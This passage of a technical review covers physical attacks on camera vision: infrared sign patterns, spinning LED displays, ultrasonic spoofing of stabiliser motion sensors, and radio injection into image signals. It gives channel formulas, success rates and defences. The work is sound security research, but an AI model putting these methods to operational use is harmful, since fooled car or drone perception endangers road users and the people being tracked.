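V_c is the pixel's value in colour channel c under ambient light alone, and V_r is its red value under the same light. The factor ρ_c, which Zimmer and colleagues fitted to photographs taken at 100 to 6,000 lux, decreases as ambient light increases. A shaded pixel keeps the value V_c. The formula assumes that a surface reflects infrared in proportion to its red value, so white and red areas change a lot and black digits hardly change.

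The search needs only the classifier's scores. It starts with randomly placed squares, replaces some of them at each step, and keeps the new arrangement if it brings the classifier closer to the desired label. As the search goes on, it replaces fewer squares at a time.

In emulated attacks on German signs, infrared light made classifiers read higher speed limits as 20 km/h in 96% of attempts at 10 lux, 92% at 2,000 lux and 41% at 4,000 lux. Making them read a stop sign as a speed limit was harder and worked in 76%, 69% and 15% of attempts at the same light levels.

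For the captured results, the researchers placed a 12-watt lamp two metres from the sign, in ambient light of about 1,000 lux. The stationary camera was usually four metres up the road from the sign, or seven metres for the hiding attack. The moving car started 30 metres away.

| Test | Speed limit lowered | Speed limit raised | Stop sign read as speed limit | Any wrong label | Sign hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
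| Indoors, stationary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outdoors, stationary | 90% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car at 10 km/h | 99.4% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Car at 30 km/h | 98.0% | 90.0% | 84.5% | 84.4% | 85.7% |

Success rates in the stationary tests are percentages of patterns, with ten patterns for each kind of attack, so 80% means that eight patterns worked. Success rates in the tests with a car are percentages of frames. When the lamp lit the sign without the film, the classifier still gave the correct label, so the printed pattern caused the errors. In further tests from four to nine metres, the average success rate was above 90% at almost every camera position.

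The captured rates for the stop sign are higher than the emulated ones, but as with the lens stickers, the two aren't comparable. The emulated rates average over many photographs and eight target speed limits, while the physical test used one pair of labels. In the moving-car results, untargeted attacks have lower success rates than targeted ones. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the two columns must come from different signs or patterns and can't be used to compare the difficulty of the two goals.

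Zimmer and colleagues argue that an attacker doesn't need access to the car's own classifier, because patterns made for one network also fool others. In emulated tests, patterns made for one classifier caused another to give a wrong label in 56% to 77% of cases, with any wrong label counted as a success. They report no such test for targeted attacks, which are the paper's main advance, so their evidence supports a weaker claim than the one they make.

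The GTSRB-IR-100 dataset, published to check the channel model, contains 100 photographs of ten signs, five on a stand and five already in place on the road, taken from zero to seven metres away. Each view appears once in ambient light and once with an added infrared lamp, and every photograph comes with the light level measured on the sign's surface. Other researchers can therefore test a channel model against known conditions, which they can't do with ordinary sign photographs.

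Attacks based on the real infrared photographs succeeded every time, while attacks that used the formula to imitate the infrared light succeeded 88% to 94% of the time. Zimmer and colleagues conclude that the formula slightly underestimates the attack. That holds for the colour change, but the dataset shows signs under an unbroken infrared light, so software must have added the squares in both cases. The comparison therefore doesn't test the blur or misalignment of a projected pattern, and the roadside tests are better evidence of those effects.

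### A spinning display on the sign

Kühr and colleagues mounted the light source on the sign itself, using a two-bladed fan with infrared LEDs along the blades. As the fan spins, the LEDs sweep out a disc, and switching them on and off at the right moments draws a full circle or separate sectors. An attacker has to visit the sign to attach the fan, but can then operate it from a distance. With the LEDs off, the spinning blades are nearly transparent to the eye.

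The camera records the whole shape only if its exposure lasts at least one rotation,

t_exp ≥ 1/f_rot,

where f_rot is the number of rotations per second. Rolling-shutter attacks need a short exposure, while this one needs a long one. Bright daylight shortens the exposure too much, so the attack is limited to dim surroundings such as dawn and night.

A program chose the position by pasting pictures of the glowing disc onto a photograph of the sign at every point of a grid, varying the brightness and perspective, and counting the wrong labels. The attack is untargeted and requires the model's output but not its parameters. Kühr and colleagues calculated positions for two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small, both trained on German signs. The table shows the share of video frames with a wrong label when a display 30 centimetres across showed a full circle.

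| Sign | Classifier | Light | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | ResNet-50 | Indoors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop | ConvNeXt small | Indoors | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h | ResNet-50 | Indoors | 3.3% | 76.7% | 100% | 56.0% |
| 30 km/h | ConvNeXt small | Indoors | 4.1% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop | ResNet-50 | Night, headlights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
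| Stop | ConvNeXt small | Night, headlights | 73.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h | ResNet-50 | Night, headlights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h | ConvNeXt small | Night, headlights | 87.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the LEDs off and the blades still spinning, both classifiers labelled every frame correctly, so the spinning device alone did not cause the errors. The most common wrong label was "no vehicles". The German sign for this is an empty white disc with a red rim, and a sign whose middle disappears in glare looks similar.

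At night the camera exposes for longer and the glare grows, which explains the better results at five metres. It is hard to explain why, also at night, ConvNeXt small mislabelled the stop sign in only 0.2% of frames at 15 metres and 7.3% at 20 with two sectors instead of a circle. Kühr and colleagues say the exposure was shorter than a rotation, but darkness should have lengthened it.

They also ran the indoor stop-sign recordings through ten other models, including two object detectors. With the full circle, no model failed in more than 9% of frames at five metres, but eight of the ten failed in every frame at 20 metres. One of those eight also misread the sign at 20 metres with the LEDs off. A car might therefore recognise the sign once it is close, though perhaps too late to react comfortably.

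A 15-centimetre display on a 30 km/h speed-limit sign caused classifiers to mislabel 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the model and the drive. The test consisted of five drives through an indoor car park, at up to 10 km/h from 30 metres away. ResNet-50 mislabelled 28% to 64% of frames across drives with the same set-up.

### What an infrared-cut filter changes

Kühr and colleagues recorded the display using the same sensor model, with and without an infrared-cut filter. Without the filter, both ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small mislabelled every image. With it, the display disappeared from the picture and both classifiers labelled every image correctly, with a mean confidence of about 93%. The display showed two sectors in the first test, and repeating the test with a full circle gave the same result.

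This is unusually clear evidence that a defence works. The sensor model, the attack and the classifiers stayed the same, so only the filter can account for the difference. The attack went from always succeeding to always failing, which is unlikely to be the result of chance or a favourable choice of threshold. The classifiers also labelled every filtered image correctly, which shows that the filter didn't protect them by spoiling the picture.

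The way a filter works makes the result even more convincing. An attacker can often get past a retrained network by searching for a new pattern, as He and colleagues did with scratched lenses, but no pattern works if the filter keeps its light from the sensor, whichever classifier the car uses. The attacker would then need more power or another wavelength. Filters start blocking at different wavelengths, and the laser in *Invisible Reflections*, at 780 nanometres, was closer to visible light than the display, at 860. Sato and colleagues show pictures with and without a filter to illustrate that it hides their laser spot, but success rates for strong lasers against cameras with various filters would be better evidence.

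Visible light passes through a filter that blocks infrared, but people can see it. Kühr and colleagues built a version of the display with coloured LEDs. Its blue, cyan and magenta circles made a stop sign unrecognisable in every frame at distances of 5 to 20 metres.

The filter also removes infrared light that the camera could use. Zimmer and colleagues say that this impairs night vision and makes lane markings harder to detect, and that refitting cars already on the road would be expensive. These objections are plausible, but none of the three papers measures how many pedestrians or lane markings a filtered camera would miss, so a manufacturer can't weigh the loss against the protection. Zimmer and colleagues also tried putting infrared-absorbing film on the sign instead of a filter in the camera, but the film made the sign much harder to recognise in ordinary light. For cameras that must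 stay sensitive to infrared, Kühr and colleagues propose software that checks for the false colour around the glare.

### Which cameras lack the filter

It is uncertain how many cars are exposed. Sato and colleagues note that manufacturers seldom disclose whether their cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light. The only model they name as lacking it is the Tesla Model 3, citing a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues. Zimmer and colleagues write that most modern vehicles often lack the filter, but they rely partly on the same study. They also name Mobileye and Mercedes as companies whose systems remain sensitive to near-infrared light, and point to patents and a recent camera module sold without a filter. This evidence shows that such cameras exist, but not how common they are in cars on the road.

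Not all cameras built for cars are sensitive to infrared. One of the two automotive cameras tested in *Invisible Reflections* came with an infrared-cut filter, which the researchers had to remove before the attack could work.

Many security cameras have an infrared-blocking filter that a small motor moves aside in the dark, when the camera lights the scene with its own infrared LEDs. The camera therefore lacks the filter's protection at night, when there is the least ambient light to mask an attacker's infrared light.

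## Sound directed at the camera's motion sensors

Cameras on phones, drones and cars often shake while collecting light, which blurs the picture. Many cameras use motion sensors to correct for this, but sound can disturb these sensors so that the correction itself causes blur.

### How a camera corrects for shake

*Optical stabilisation* shifts the lens or the image sensor to keep the image still on the sensor when the camera moves. *Mechanical stabilisation* turns the whole camera on a motorised mount called a gimbal. *Digital stabilisation* corrects the frames in software.

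A false motion reading affects each type of stabilisation differently. An optical stabiliser moves the lens during the exposure, which smears the light across neighbouring pixels. A gimbal swings the whole camera, so objects also jump to new positions from one frame to the next. Digital stabilisation works on frames that the sensor has already recorded, so a false reading should mostly shift or warp them.

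The measurements come from an accelerometer, which senses acceleration in a straight line, and a gyroscope, which senses rotation. In cameras, both are chips with microscopic moving parts. An accelerometer contains a mass on springs. When the chip accelerates, the mass lags behind, and the chip detects the displacement as a change in capacitance. A gyroscope keeps its mass vibrating. When the chip rotates, the mass also swings sideways, and the size of that swing indicates the speed of rotation.

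### How sound produces a false reading

A mass on springs has a natural frequency at which small pushes add up, as they do on a playground swing. Sound supplies such pushes, so a tone close to that frequency makes the mass swing widely even though the chip is at rest. The motion grows in proportion to the strength of the sound. Some sensors resonate at pitches too high for people to hear.

A reading that changes direction thousands of times a second would be too fast for a stabiliser to follow. It becomes slow enough because the chip reads the position of the mass only at intervals. If the chip takes f_s readings a second, a tone of frequency f appears in them as a much slower one, with the frequency

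f_d = |f − n · f_s|,

where n is the whole number that makes f_d smallest. A spoked wheel can seem to stand still on film for the same reason. When f is an exact multiple of f_s, the chip catches the mass at the same point of every swing and reports a constant movement. When f is one cycle per second off, the reported movement changes direction slowly, completing one cycle each second.

An attacker can therefore adjust the sound's pitch and loudness to choose roughly what movement the chip reports. Ji and colleagues took this method from earlier work on accelerometers, where it controlled the readings for several seconds at a time. They also cite an experiment in which sound directed at a gyroscope made a drone crash.

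### From a false reading to a blurred picture

*Poltergeist* links this weakness of motion sensors to the mistakes object detectors make on blurred pictures. Its channel model assumes an ideal stabiliser, which moves the camera by exactly the opposite of the sensor readings. The resulting blur depends on the exposure time, T.

Suppose the accelerometer falsely reports a sideways or vertical acceleration a. Starting from rest, the stabiliser moves the camera by ½ · a · T² during the exposure. Through a lens of focal length f, an object at distance u then shifts on the sensor by

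f · a · T² / (2u).

Every pixel shifts by the same amount, which gives a *linear blur*. If the false acceleration points towards the scene or away from it, pixels move along lines through the centre of the picture, and a pixel at distance r from the centre moves by r · a · T² / (2u). This is a *radial blur*. A false rotation ω around the camera's line of sight turns the picture by an angle ωT, so a pixel at distance r from the centre of rotation moves by

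ω · T · r,

which is a *rotational blur*.

For example, a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second (about 29 degrees per second) turns the picture by one sixtieth of a radian during an exposure of 1/30 of a second. A pixel 500 pixels from the centre moves by about 8 pixels, while pixels near the centre hardly move.

A shorter exposure weakens the effect, and at 1/500 of a second the same pixel moves by only half a pixel. Linear and radial blur shrink even faster, with the square of the exposure time, and they also shrink with distance. With a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 1/30 of a second, a false acceleration as strong as gravity shifts an object ten metres away by about half a pixel. False rotation is therefore a much more promising way to blur distant objects. Ji and colleagues capped both the false acceleration and the false rotation in their calculations,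 so their emulated results are only as realistic as those caps.

To predict the blurred picture B, the model averages the clear picture X along the path that each pixel takes:

B(i, j) = (1/T) · ∫ X(i + p(t), j + q(t)) dt, taken over the exposure.

Here p(t) and q(t) are the vertical and horizontal shifts at time t. In practice, a program averages several shifted copies of the picture.

### Searching for a blur that changes the output

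The attacker in *Poltergeist* sees only the detector's boxes, labels and confidence scores, so they cannot use the detector's gradients. But they have only four numbers to choose: the false acceleration along three axes and the false rotation around the line of sight. Ji and colleagues searched for these numbers with *Bayesian optimisation*, which tries a few blurs and fits a statistical estimate of how the result depends on the four numbers, including how uncertain the estimate is for untried blurs. It then tests a blur that looks promising or has a very uncertain result, updates the estimate and repeats.

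The search has one of three goals. For a hiding attack, it lowers the detector's confidence in an object until the detector stops reporting it. For a creation attack, it raises the confidence in an object of the desired class and penalises overlap with boxes from the original picture, so that the object is new. For an alteration attack, it favours overlap with the original box, so that the same object gets a new label. All three also penalise strong blur, because it requires stronger sound.

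### Results on driving photographs

For the emulated tests, Ji and colleagues took 200 images from each of two road-scene datasets, BDD100K and KITTI. They used five object detectors: Faster R-CNN, three versions of YOLO, and the detector in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. They counted six classes as relevant to driving: people, cars, trucks, buses, traffic lights and stop signs.

The paper defines a category between untargeted and targeted attacks, called *scenario-targeted*. A scenario-targeted creation attack succeeds if any of the six relevant classes appears. A scenario-targeted alteration attack succeeds if the detector labels a relevant object as an irrelevant one, such as a car as a bird, or the reverse. The table gives the range of success rates across detectors and picture collections.

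| Goal | Any label | Scenario-targeted | One exact class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | 69.5% to 97.9% | 68.5% to 96.9% | 16.6% to 46.2% |
| Alteration | 67.0% to 99.6% | 82.2% to 98.2% | 16.6% to 34.1% |

Hiding attacks succeeded against every relevant object with every detector. For scenario-targeted attacks, the paper reports average success rates of 87.9% for creation and 95.1% for alteration. These averages match the results for four detectors. The scenario-targeted tests did not include the fifth, Apollo's, although the paper's summary describes the averages as covering all five.

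The low rates in the last column combine classes with very different results. Attempts to create a car succeeded in 57.5% to 90.5% of pictures, depending on the detector and the collection, while attempts to create a stop sign succeeded in 0.5% to 16.5%. Blur can only rearrange colours that are already in the picture, so a smeared patch of road can apparently pass for a car but rarely for a red stop sign. For the same reason, alteration works best between things that look alike. With YOLO V3, Ji and colleagues found, for every bus, a blur that turned it into a car.

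The 100% success rate for hiding objects is the least surprising result, since enough blur will hide anything from a detector. Ji and colleagues don't compare their calculated blurs with random ones of the same strength, so it is unclear how much the search for effective blurs contributes to hiding. The search must contribute more when the attacker wants the detector to report one specific class.

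The paper also breaks down the BDD100K results by scene, weather, time of day and picture resolution. The rates varied little, except that those for creation and alteration were slightly lower at night. (The paper gives identical picture counts for the three kinds of weather and the three times of day, 103, 64 and 33, so one set is probably a copying error.) The comparison is a limited guide to real cameras because the program blurred finished photographs. A real camera exposes for longer at night, and the formulas predict that the same sound would then cause more blur.

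### A phone in a moving car

For the captured results, Ji and colleagues mounted a Samsung phone with optical and digital stabilisation in a car as the car's camera. They placed an ultrasonic loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from it, inside the car, and drove through a city at 20 to 30 km/h. For each attack they took a clear picture of the scene, calculated a suitable blur on a remote server and played the sound. Once the sound had settled, they recorded five seconds of video, or 150 frames. They made twelve videos, one for each goal in each of four places, and ran Faster R-CNN on the frames. The table shows each attack's goal and the percentage of frames in which it succeeded.

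| Place | Hiding | Creation | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | person, 98.1% | truck, 17.1% | car to bus, 81.4% |
| City crossroad | car, 100% | bus, 75.7% | car to boat, 54.4% |
| Tunnel | car, 100% | truck, 43.9% | traffic light to person, 15.0% |
| Campus road | car, 95.2% | person, 37.9% | car to person, 21.7% |
| Average | 98.3% | 43.7% | 43.1% |

At these speeds the car travels 28 to 42 metres in five seconds, so a blur calculated for one picture had to keep working as the view changed. Hiding attacks still work easily under these conditions because they don't depend on the details of the scene. Creation and alteration attacks are harder because the blur has to produce a particular shape, so average success rates above 40% for one exact class are more impressive than they look.

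The 1,800 frames provide less evidence than 1,800 independent images would, because successive frames of a video show nearly the same picture. Each cell of the table covers one attempt in one place. Apart from the two rates of 100%, none of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of frames out of 150, so the number of frames counted is also uncertain. Ji and colleagues don't report how often the detector missed the person or the cars in matching videos without sound.

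In tests, white noise, conversation and tones of other pitches, played as loudly as the attack sound, barely changed the phone's sensor readings. Road noise is therefore unlikely to disturb the attack or cause the same blur by accident.

Range is the main obstacle. Ji and colleagues moved the speaker from 10 to 120 centimetres away and measured how much power it needed to produce a gyroscope reading of 0.5 radians per second. A modest amplifier was still enough at 1.1 metres. But this test measured only the sensor's reading and did not check whether the detector still made mistakes. The paper's attack scenarios include a roadside loudspeaker, which would usually be several metres from a passing camera. A loudspeaker stuck to the car, or one of the car's own speakers under the attacker's control, would be closer to the tested distances.

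The tests also did not include a camera built into a car. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this and write that it is unclear which products are at risk. The attack requires a stabiliser that relies on motion sensors, and a camera fixed firmly to the windscreen may not have one.

The extended journal version, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2024), tests two lane-detection systems in addition to object detectors.

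### A printed patch that needs the sound

Causing a specific error is difficult with *Poltergeist* because the attacker can only use what is already in the scene. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction by adding a printed patch that has no effect on a car's detector until sound blurs the picture. This lets the attacker target one car, whereas an ordinary adversarial patch affects every passing car, so a test car could find it.

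To design the patch, a program minimises

L_pos + λ · L_neg + α · L_TV + β · L_content,

averaged over many pictures, positions of the patch and random distortions. L_pos is low if the patch causes the desired mistake under the blur from the sound. L_neg is low if it causes no mistake otherwise, including under other blurs, such as those from ordinary driving. L_TV discourages fine detail, as in SLAP, and L_content makes the patch resemble a harmless picture. The constants λ, α and β set the weights. The search uses gradients, so the attacker needs a model similar to the target's and relies on the patch fooling both.

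In *Poltergeist*, the program first chooses a blur and the attacker then tries to produce it with sound. This can fail because two axes of a gyroscope often resonate at the same pitch, so the attacker cannot control them separately. For TPatch, Zhu and colleagues reversed the order and first recorded the blur from a sound that was easy to produce. They then estimated the *point spread function*, which describes how the blur spreads the light of a single point, by searching for the function that best turned the clear picture into the blurred one. They used this function to find the blur's strength and direction, and designed the patch to respond to that blur.

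A constant false reading is hard to maintain because small errors in the sound's pitch make it drift. Zhu and colleagues instead chose a sound that makes the false reading complete one full cycle during each exposure, so the blur looks much the same wherever in the cycle the exposure starts.

In outdoor tests with a real vehicle, hiding attacks succeeded in up to 100% of 150 consecutive frames and creation attacks in up to 86.4%. These are best results rather than averages, so they can't be compared directly with the 98.3% and 43.7% from *Poltergeist*. They do show that an easily produced blur can be enough to create a chosen object, but the attacker has to place a patch in the scene beforehand, and the sound still has to reach the motion sensor.

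### Vibration leaves double edges

The blur in TPatch comes from a back-and-forth movement, which leaves a different trace from a movement in one direction. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, describe it with the *arcsine distribution*. If the image moves as A · sin(2πt/T) during the exposure, the share of time it spends near position x is proportional to

1 / (π · √(A² − x²)), for x between −A and A.

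The image moves fastest through the middle of its path and slows down before it reverses. It spends about 29% of the exposure in the outermost tenth of the path (both ends combined) and about 6% in the middle tenth. An edge in the scene therefore leaves two fairly clear copies with a faint smear between them. Out-of-focus blur is usually modelled with a bell curve, which is heaviest in the middle and leaves one soft edge, so a detector trained to tolerate soft edges may not handle double edges.

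Bouzidi and colleagues used this kind of blur to attack trackers, programs that try to follow each person from frame to frame without confusing their identities. The trackers they tested use information from earlier frames, so an error can outlast the blur that caused it. In one example, a tracker still had not recovered the pedestrians' original identities 15 frames after the attack. This is relevant to whether a brief attack can affect a complete system, because tracking would otherwise be expected to smooth over a few bad frames.

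On two collections of pedestrian videos, the blur lowered the scores of five trackers by 5 to 19 points on a 100-point scale that combines detection and tracking. Under the acoustic attack, two of the trackers lost more points in the crowded collection and three lost fewer, although Bouzidi and colleagues conclude from their tests that attacks on the sensor do more damage in crowded scenes.

The paper describes the blur more realistically and keeps its strength within limits taken from earlier experiments with real phones, but it generates all the attacked frames in software and doesn't test the attack on hardware. The attacker also knew the tracker's internals, and computing one digital attack took about three seconds per frame, which is far too slow for live video.

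### Shaking a webcam with low notes

In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) played low, audible notes at an ordinary webcam without image stabilisation. They suspect that the sound moved its autofocus lens, which is light and can slide back and forth. The attack physically vibrates parts of the camera and does not depend on false readings from a motion sensor, so it could affect cameras that *Poltergeist* cannot.

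The webcam filmed 100 photographs on a monitor, for three seconds each, while a speaker played one steady note. The researchers ran YOLO11, a recent object detector, on the video. Most pitches had little effect, but in two narrow frequency bands the detection rate fell by nearly 10% compared with silence, and average confidence fell by more than 7%. The detector also mislabeled some objects and detected some that were not there, such as a person on a stretch of road.

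The effect is small compared with the rates for ultrasound. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues define the detection rate as the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. An object that disappears completely isn't counted, so the rate doesn't measure how many objects the sound hid. The researchers chose the notes by their visible effect rather than calculating them to produce a particular mistake.

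The paper's main argument for low-frequency sound is that it travels farther, because air absorbs ultrasound quickly and low frequencies bend around obstacles more easily. But the researchers fixed the webcam rigidly to the speaker, so the vibration could reach it through solid contact, and they did not test any distance. Within a metre or so, most of the loss comes from sound spreading out, which weakens low and high frequencies alike. The advantage of low frequencies would appear over tens of metres, but at that range they are hard to focus into a beam, and people would hear many of them. The experiment shows that a wider range of hardware is vulnerable, but it does not show how far away an attacker could stand.

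### Turning a drone's camera towards the wrong person

When a camera is mounted on a gimbal, a false motion-sensor reading turns the whole camera. Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used this in *Banshee* to try to make drones that follow a person or vehicle switch to another target of the same kind. The attack changes the drone's behaviour but not any label, so it isn't an alteration attack.

In each new frame, a tracker has to identify the object it was following. Some trackers predict where the target will be and choose the detection that overlaps most with the prediction. Others compare appearance, but search only near the target's last position. Both rely on the target moving little between frames. When the gimbal swings, everything in the picture shifts, and a second person can end up near the first person's predicted or last position. The larger of the two gimbal models in the simulations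 could turn sideways at up to 2.35 radians per second. At 30 frames a second and a distance of ten metres, that shifts the view by almost 80 centimetres per frame, while the two pedestrians were only one to two metres apart.

Steady sound would only make the gimbal rock back and forth, so Li and colleagues watched its movement and shifted the sound wave by half a cycle whenever the gimbal started to turn the wrong way. This reverses the sensor's false reading, so the camera keeps drifting in one direction. Before the attack, they measured how an identical gimbal responded to sounds of various pitches and strengths, and found that its movement was almost exactly proportional to the sound's strength. During the attack, a program followed both people with its own sensors, ran a stand-in for the drone's tracker and planned the next movement four times a second.

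In simulations with five trackers and two gimbals, the tracker switched to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and lost both targets in another 18.6%. Switches were rare without the attack, even in gusty wind, which is good evidence that the planned movement caused them. Losses are weaker evidence of the attack's effect for at least one tracker, SORT, which lost its target in 75% of windy trials without any attack. Trackers designed to be more robust did not resist the attack better, and they held on more firmly to wrong targets as well as right ones.

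Li and colleagues then tested a commercial drone, with ten trials for each tracker in each setting.

| Setting | Tracker | Switched to the wrong target | Switched or lost the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench, vibrating device attached | five research trackers | 60% to 90% | 90% to 100% |
| Bench, loudspeaker without contact | five research trackers | 60% to 100% | 90% to 100% |
| In flight, vibrating device attached | the drone's own | 60% | 80% |

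The paper's headline success rate of 95.5% averages the last column over all eleven combinations, ten of which were tested on the bench. The flight test is the most realistic, and its lower figure is the most important. A flying drone with unknown software switched to the wrong person in six of ten trials, a system-level success that none of the experiments with blur demonstrated.

The flight test was not a remote attack, because before take-off someone had attached the vibrating device and a motion sensor that reported the gimbal's position. The contact-free loudspeaker worked about as well on the bench, but it stood about 10 centimetres from the gimbal, the same distance as in *Poltergeist* five years earlier. Li and colleagues suggest that long-range ultrasonic emitters or lasers could extend the attack beyond 100 metres, but did not test this. Sound from a small source loses 20 decibels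 for every tenfold increase in distance, so at ten metres the same speaker would need 10,000 times the power to have the same effect, before counting absorption by the air. A more focused beam would need less power but would have to stay aimed at a moving drone.

The attacker also needs one of the two people in the scene to be an accomplice, who must stand close to the other person, preferably along the direction in which the gimbal swings most easily. Li and colleagues left crowds for future work. In the simulations, the drone flew low enough for people to appear fairly large. When it flew at 20 metres instead of 10, switches were much rarer and the tracker lost its target more often.

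### Shielding, filtering and redesign

The most direct protection is to keep the sound away from the sensor. Ji and colleagues suggest surrounding the sensor with a fabric of fine metal fibres or with an *acoustic metamaterial*, a structure whose small repeated shapes block sound of certain pitches. Shielding reduces the push on the mass regardless of which false reading the attacker wants, but it adds bulk, and a gimbal must remain free to turn. It would also do little against a vibrating device attached to the housing, because the vibration reaches the sensor through solid parts.

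A second measure is a *low-pass filter*, a circuit that removes fast changes from the signal before the chip takes its readings. Camera shake is slow compared with the tones in the ultrasonic attacks, so a filter can in principle remove the false signal and keep the real one. The filter has to come before the readings because once the chip has recorded a fast vibration as a slow or constant movement, software cannot recognise it by its frequency.

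Manufacturers could also redesign the sensor, for example by improving the circuit that digitizes its signal. In *Banshee*, Li and colleagues consider such hardware changes expensive and realistic mainly for future drones, because existing drones use standard parts and much of the gimbal would have to be rebuilt. Neither they nor Ji and colleagues test any of these measures against their attacks, so there is no figure for how much a shield or filter would lower the success rate.

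A filter in the motion sensor would not protect the webcam, because the sound shakes the lens itself. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues attribute this to a lack of damping, so stiffer or better cushioned lens mounts might help. Low-frequency sound also passes through thin shielding more easily than ultrasound does.

Existing camera settings could offer some protection. The formulas for blur imply that shorter exposures would reduce it, although they would also sharpen the stripes from flickering lamps. A short exposure doesn't stop a gimbal from swinging between frames, but in Li and colleagues' simulations, recording 60 frames a second instead of 30 reduced the number of switches because the picture shifted less between frames. Ji and colleagues also propose a second stage of stabilisation that uses only the picture, not the motion sensors. It could correct a false shift but could not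 fully restore detail lost to blur.

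## Radio-frequency interference with the image signal

Light and sound alter a picture while the sensor is recording it, whereas radio waves can alter it afterwards, when the recorded values travel to the processor as small voltages. The transmitter doesn't need a clear view of the lens, because a radio wave pushes electrons back and forth in any wire or circuit trace it reaches. This adds a voltage to the signal, and the next component measures the sum of the two and can't separate them.

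The effect of radio-frequency interference depends on whether the image signal is analogue or digital when the interference reaches it. In an analogue signal, the voltage represents brightness, so an added voltage makes pixels brighter or darker. If the signal is already digital, an added voltage corrupts the data, and the camera may discard whole rows of the picture.

### Adding brightness to a CCD picture

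In a CMOS sensor, each pixel has its own measuring circuit. A *charge-coupled device* (CCD) instead shifts the charges from all its pixels, row by row, to a single amplifier, which measures them one after another. CMOS sensors have replaced CCDs in phones and cars, but CCDs are still used in microscopes, medical equipment and industrial inspection.

Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, argue that this design makes CCDs especially vulnerable. The charges travel a long way before the amplifier measures them, and the amplifier strengthens the attacker's contribution along with the real one. Their channel model for a pixel's brightness is

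Y = α · (C_l + C_m),

where α is the amplification, C_l the charge from light and C_m the charge from the radio signal. Because the pixels pass through the amplifier one at a time, a short burst can brighten a single pixel. An attacker can therefore draw a picture by varying the strength of the signal in step with the readout.

An attacker can often calculate the readout rate from a datasheet by multiplying the number of pixels in a frame by the number of frames per second. But without access to the camera's output, the attacker doesn't know when a frame begins, so the injected picture appears at a random position and may continue into the next frame. The attacker also can't choose the picture's colours without knowing whether a burst will hit a red, green or blue pixel.

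Köhler and colleagues put a camera in a dark box, with the transmitter 3 centimetres away, and injected a conference banner that Google's image-recognition service could read. A black background is the easiest case for this attack because the attack adds brightness. They then lit two barcodes as in a warehouse and injected random noise to hide them from a standard barcode reader. With enough exposure or amplification, the reader found the codes in more than 99% of frames without the attack. At one such setting, the attack reduced this to 1%, although a person could hardly see the noise. They tested each setting on 500 frames with the attack and 500 without. The attack became weaker at longer exposures, so the 1% is a best case for the attacker.

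The disturbance also faded with distance and was no longer substantial at 50 centimetres, the farthest their shielded box allowed. The researchers saw no effect on two CMOS cameras at any frequency they tried. They took this as support for their explanation but did not rule out other radio attacks on CMOS cameras.

### Controlling shape, brightness and colour

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GhostShot*, showed that an attacker can also darken a CCD picture. The camera samples the incoming voltage at regular intervals. As with sound and motion sensors, a wave whose frequency is an exact multiple of the sampling rate therefore has a constant effect. It adds to every sample

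V · sin φ,

where V is the strength of the wave and φ its phase, the point in its cycle at which the camera samples it. A positive value brightens the pixel and a negative value darkens it. By changing V and φ during the readout, the attacker can draw light and dark shapes on an ordinary background.

To produce colour, the attacker needs a frequency halfway between two such multiples. Successive samples then catch opposite points of the wave, so one pixel becomes brighter and the next darker. In a row that alternates between red and green filters, this strengthens one colour and weakens the other, and the same happens in rows with green and blue filters. The attacker has one setting for each kind of row, so they can produce every hue but can't choose how vivid it is.

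Ren and colleagues injected patterns into 15 commercial CCD cameras in their original housings. On a scale of 255 steps, they could brighten the pictures of the nine analogue cameras by 114 to 156 steps and darken them by 87 to 138. They could brighten the pictures of the six digital cameras by only 41 to 103 steps and darken them by 34 to 88, so the injected patterns have less contrast. For five of the digital cameras, the researchers list only frequencies that produce coloured patterns, and none that produce grey ones.

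Ren and colleagues injected false road objects, forest fires, signs of cancer and QR codes from 7 centimetres away, and misled the software meant to recognise them. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, report the effect as a drop of up to 71% in the F1 score. This score reflects both false reports and missed objects, so the figure is not an attack success rate. Fitzsimmons and Czajka also say the cameras had no housings, which contradicts Ren and colleagues' account.

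### How lost rows become coloured stripes

Most CMOS cameras send the picture from sensor to processor as digital data. Users of phones, webcams and small computer boards had long reported purple stripes across their pictures. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) traced such stripes to the connection between sensor and processor. They held a transmitting probe over the sensor, the cable and the processor in turn while shielding the other two. Stripes appeared only when the probe was over the cable.

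One of the connection's two existing protections against interference was *differential signalling*, which sends each stream of data over a pair of wires with opposite voltages. The receiver uses only the difference between the two voltages, so interference that affects both wires equally cancels out. Jiang and colleagues measured the two wires under attack and found that the interference affected them unequally, so part of it remained in the difference.

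The other protection is a check on the data. The sensor sends a short code calculated from each row, and the processor compares this code with the row it receives. The check detected the errors, but the processor caused the stripes by discarding the damaged row and writing the next one in its place, as if no row were missing.

Losing a row can change the picture's colours because rows of blue and green filters alternate with rows of green and red ones. After one lost row, the processor applies the wrong filter colours to all the rows below. It reads green values as red or blue, and red and blue values as green. Green values are usually the highest, so the picture turns purple. A second lost row restores the correct order, which leaves a purple stripe between the two gaps. Any odd number of lost rows has this effect, but the colours don't change if an even number are lost together. The missing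 rows also leave the frame too short, so its last rows still contain the previous picture.

The attacker can choose the position, width and number of the stripes by timing the bursts. Jiang and colleagues detected when a frame begins by picking up the weak magnetic field from the camera's data cable. Ren and colleagues later used this method to place patterns in CCD pictures.

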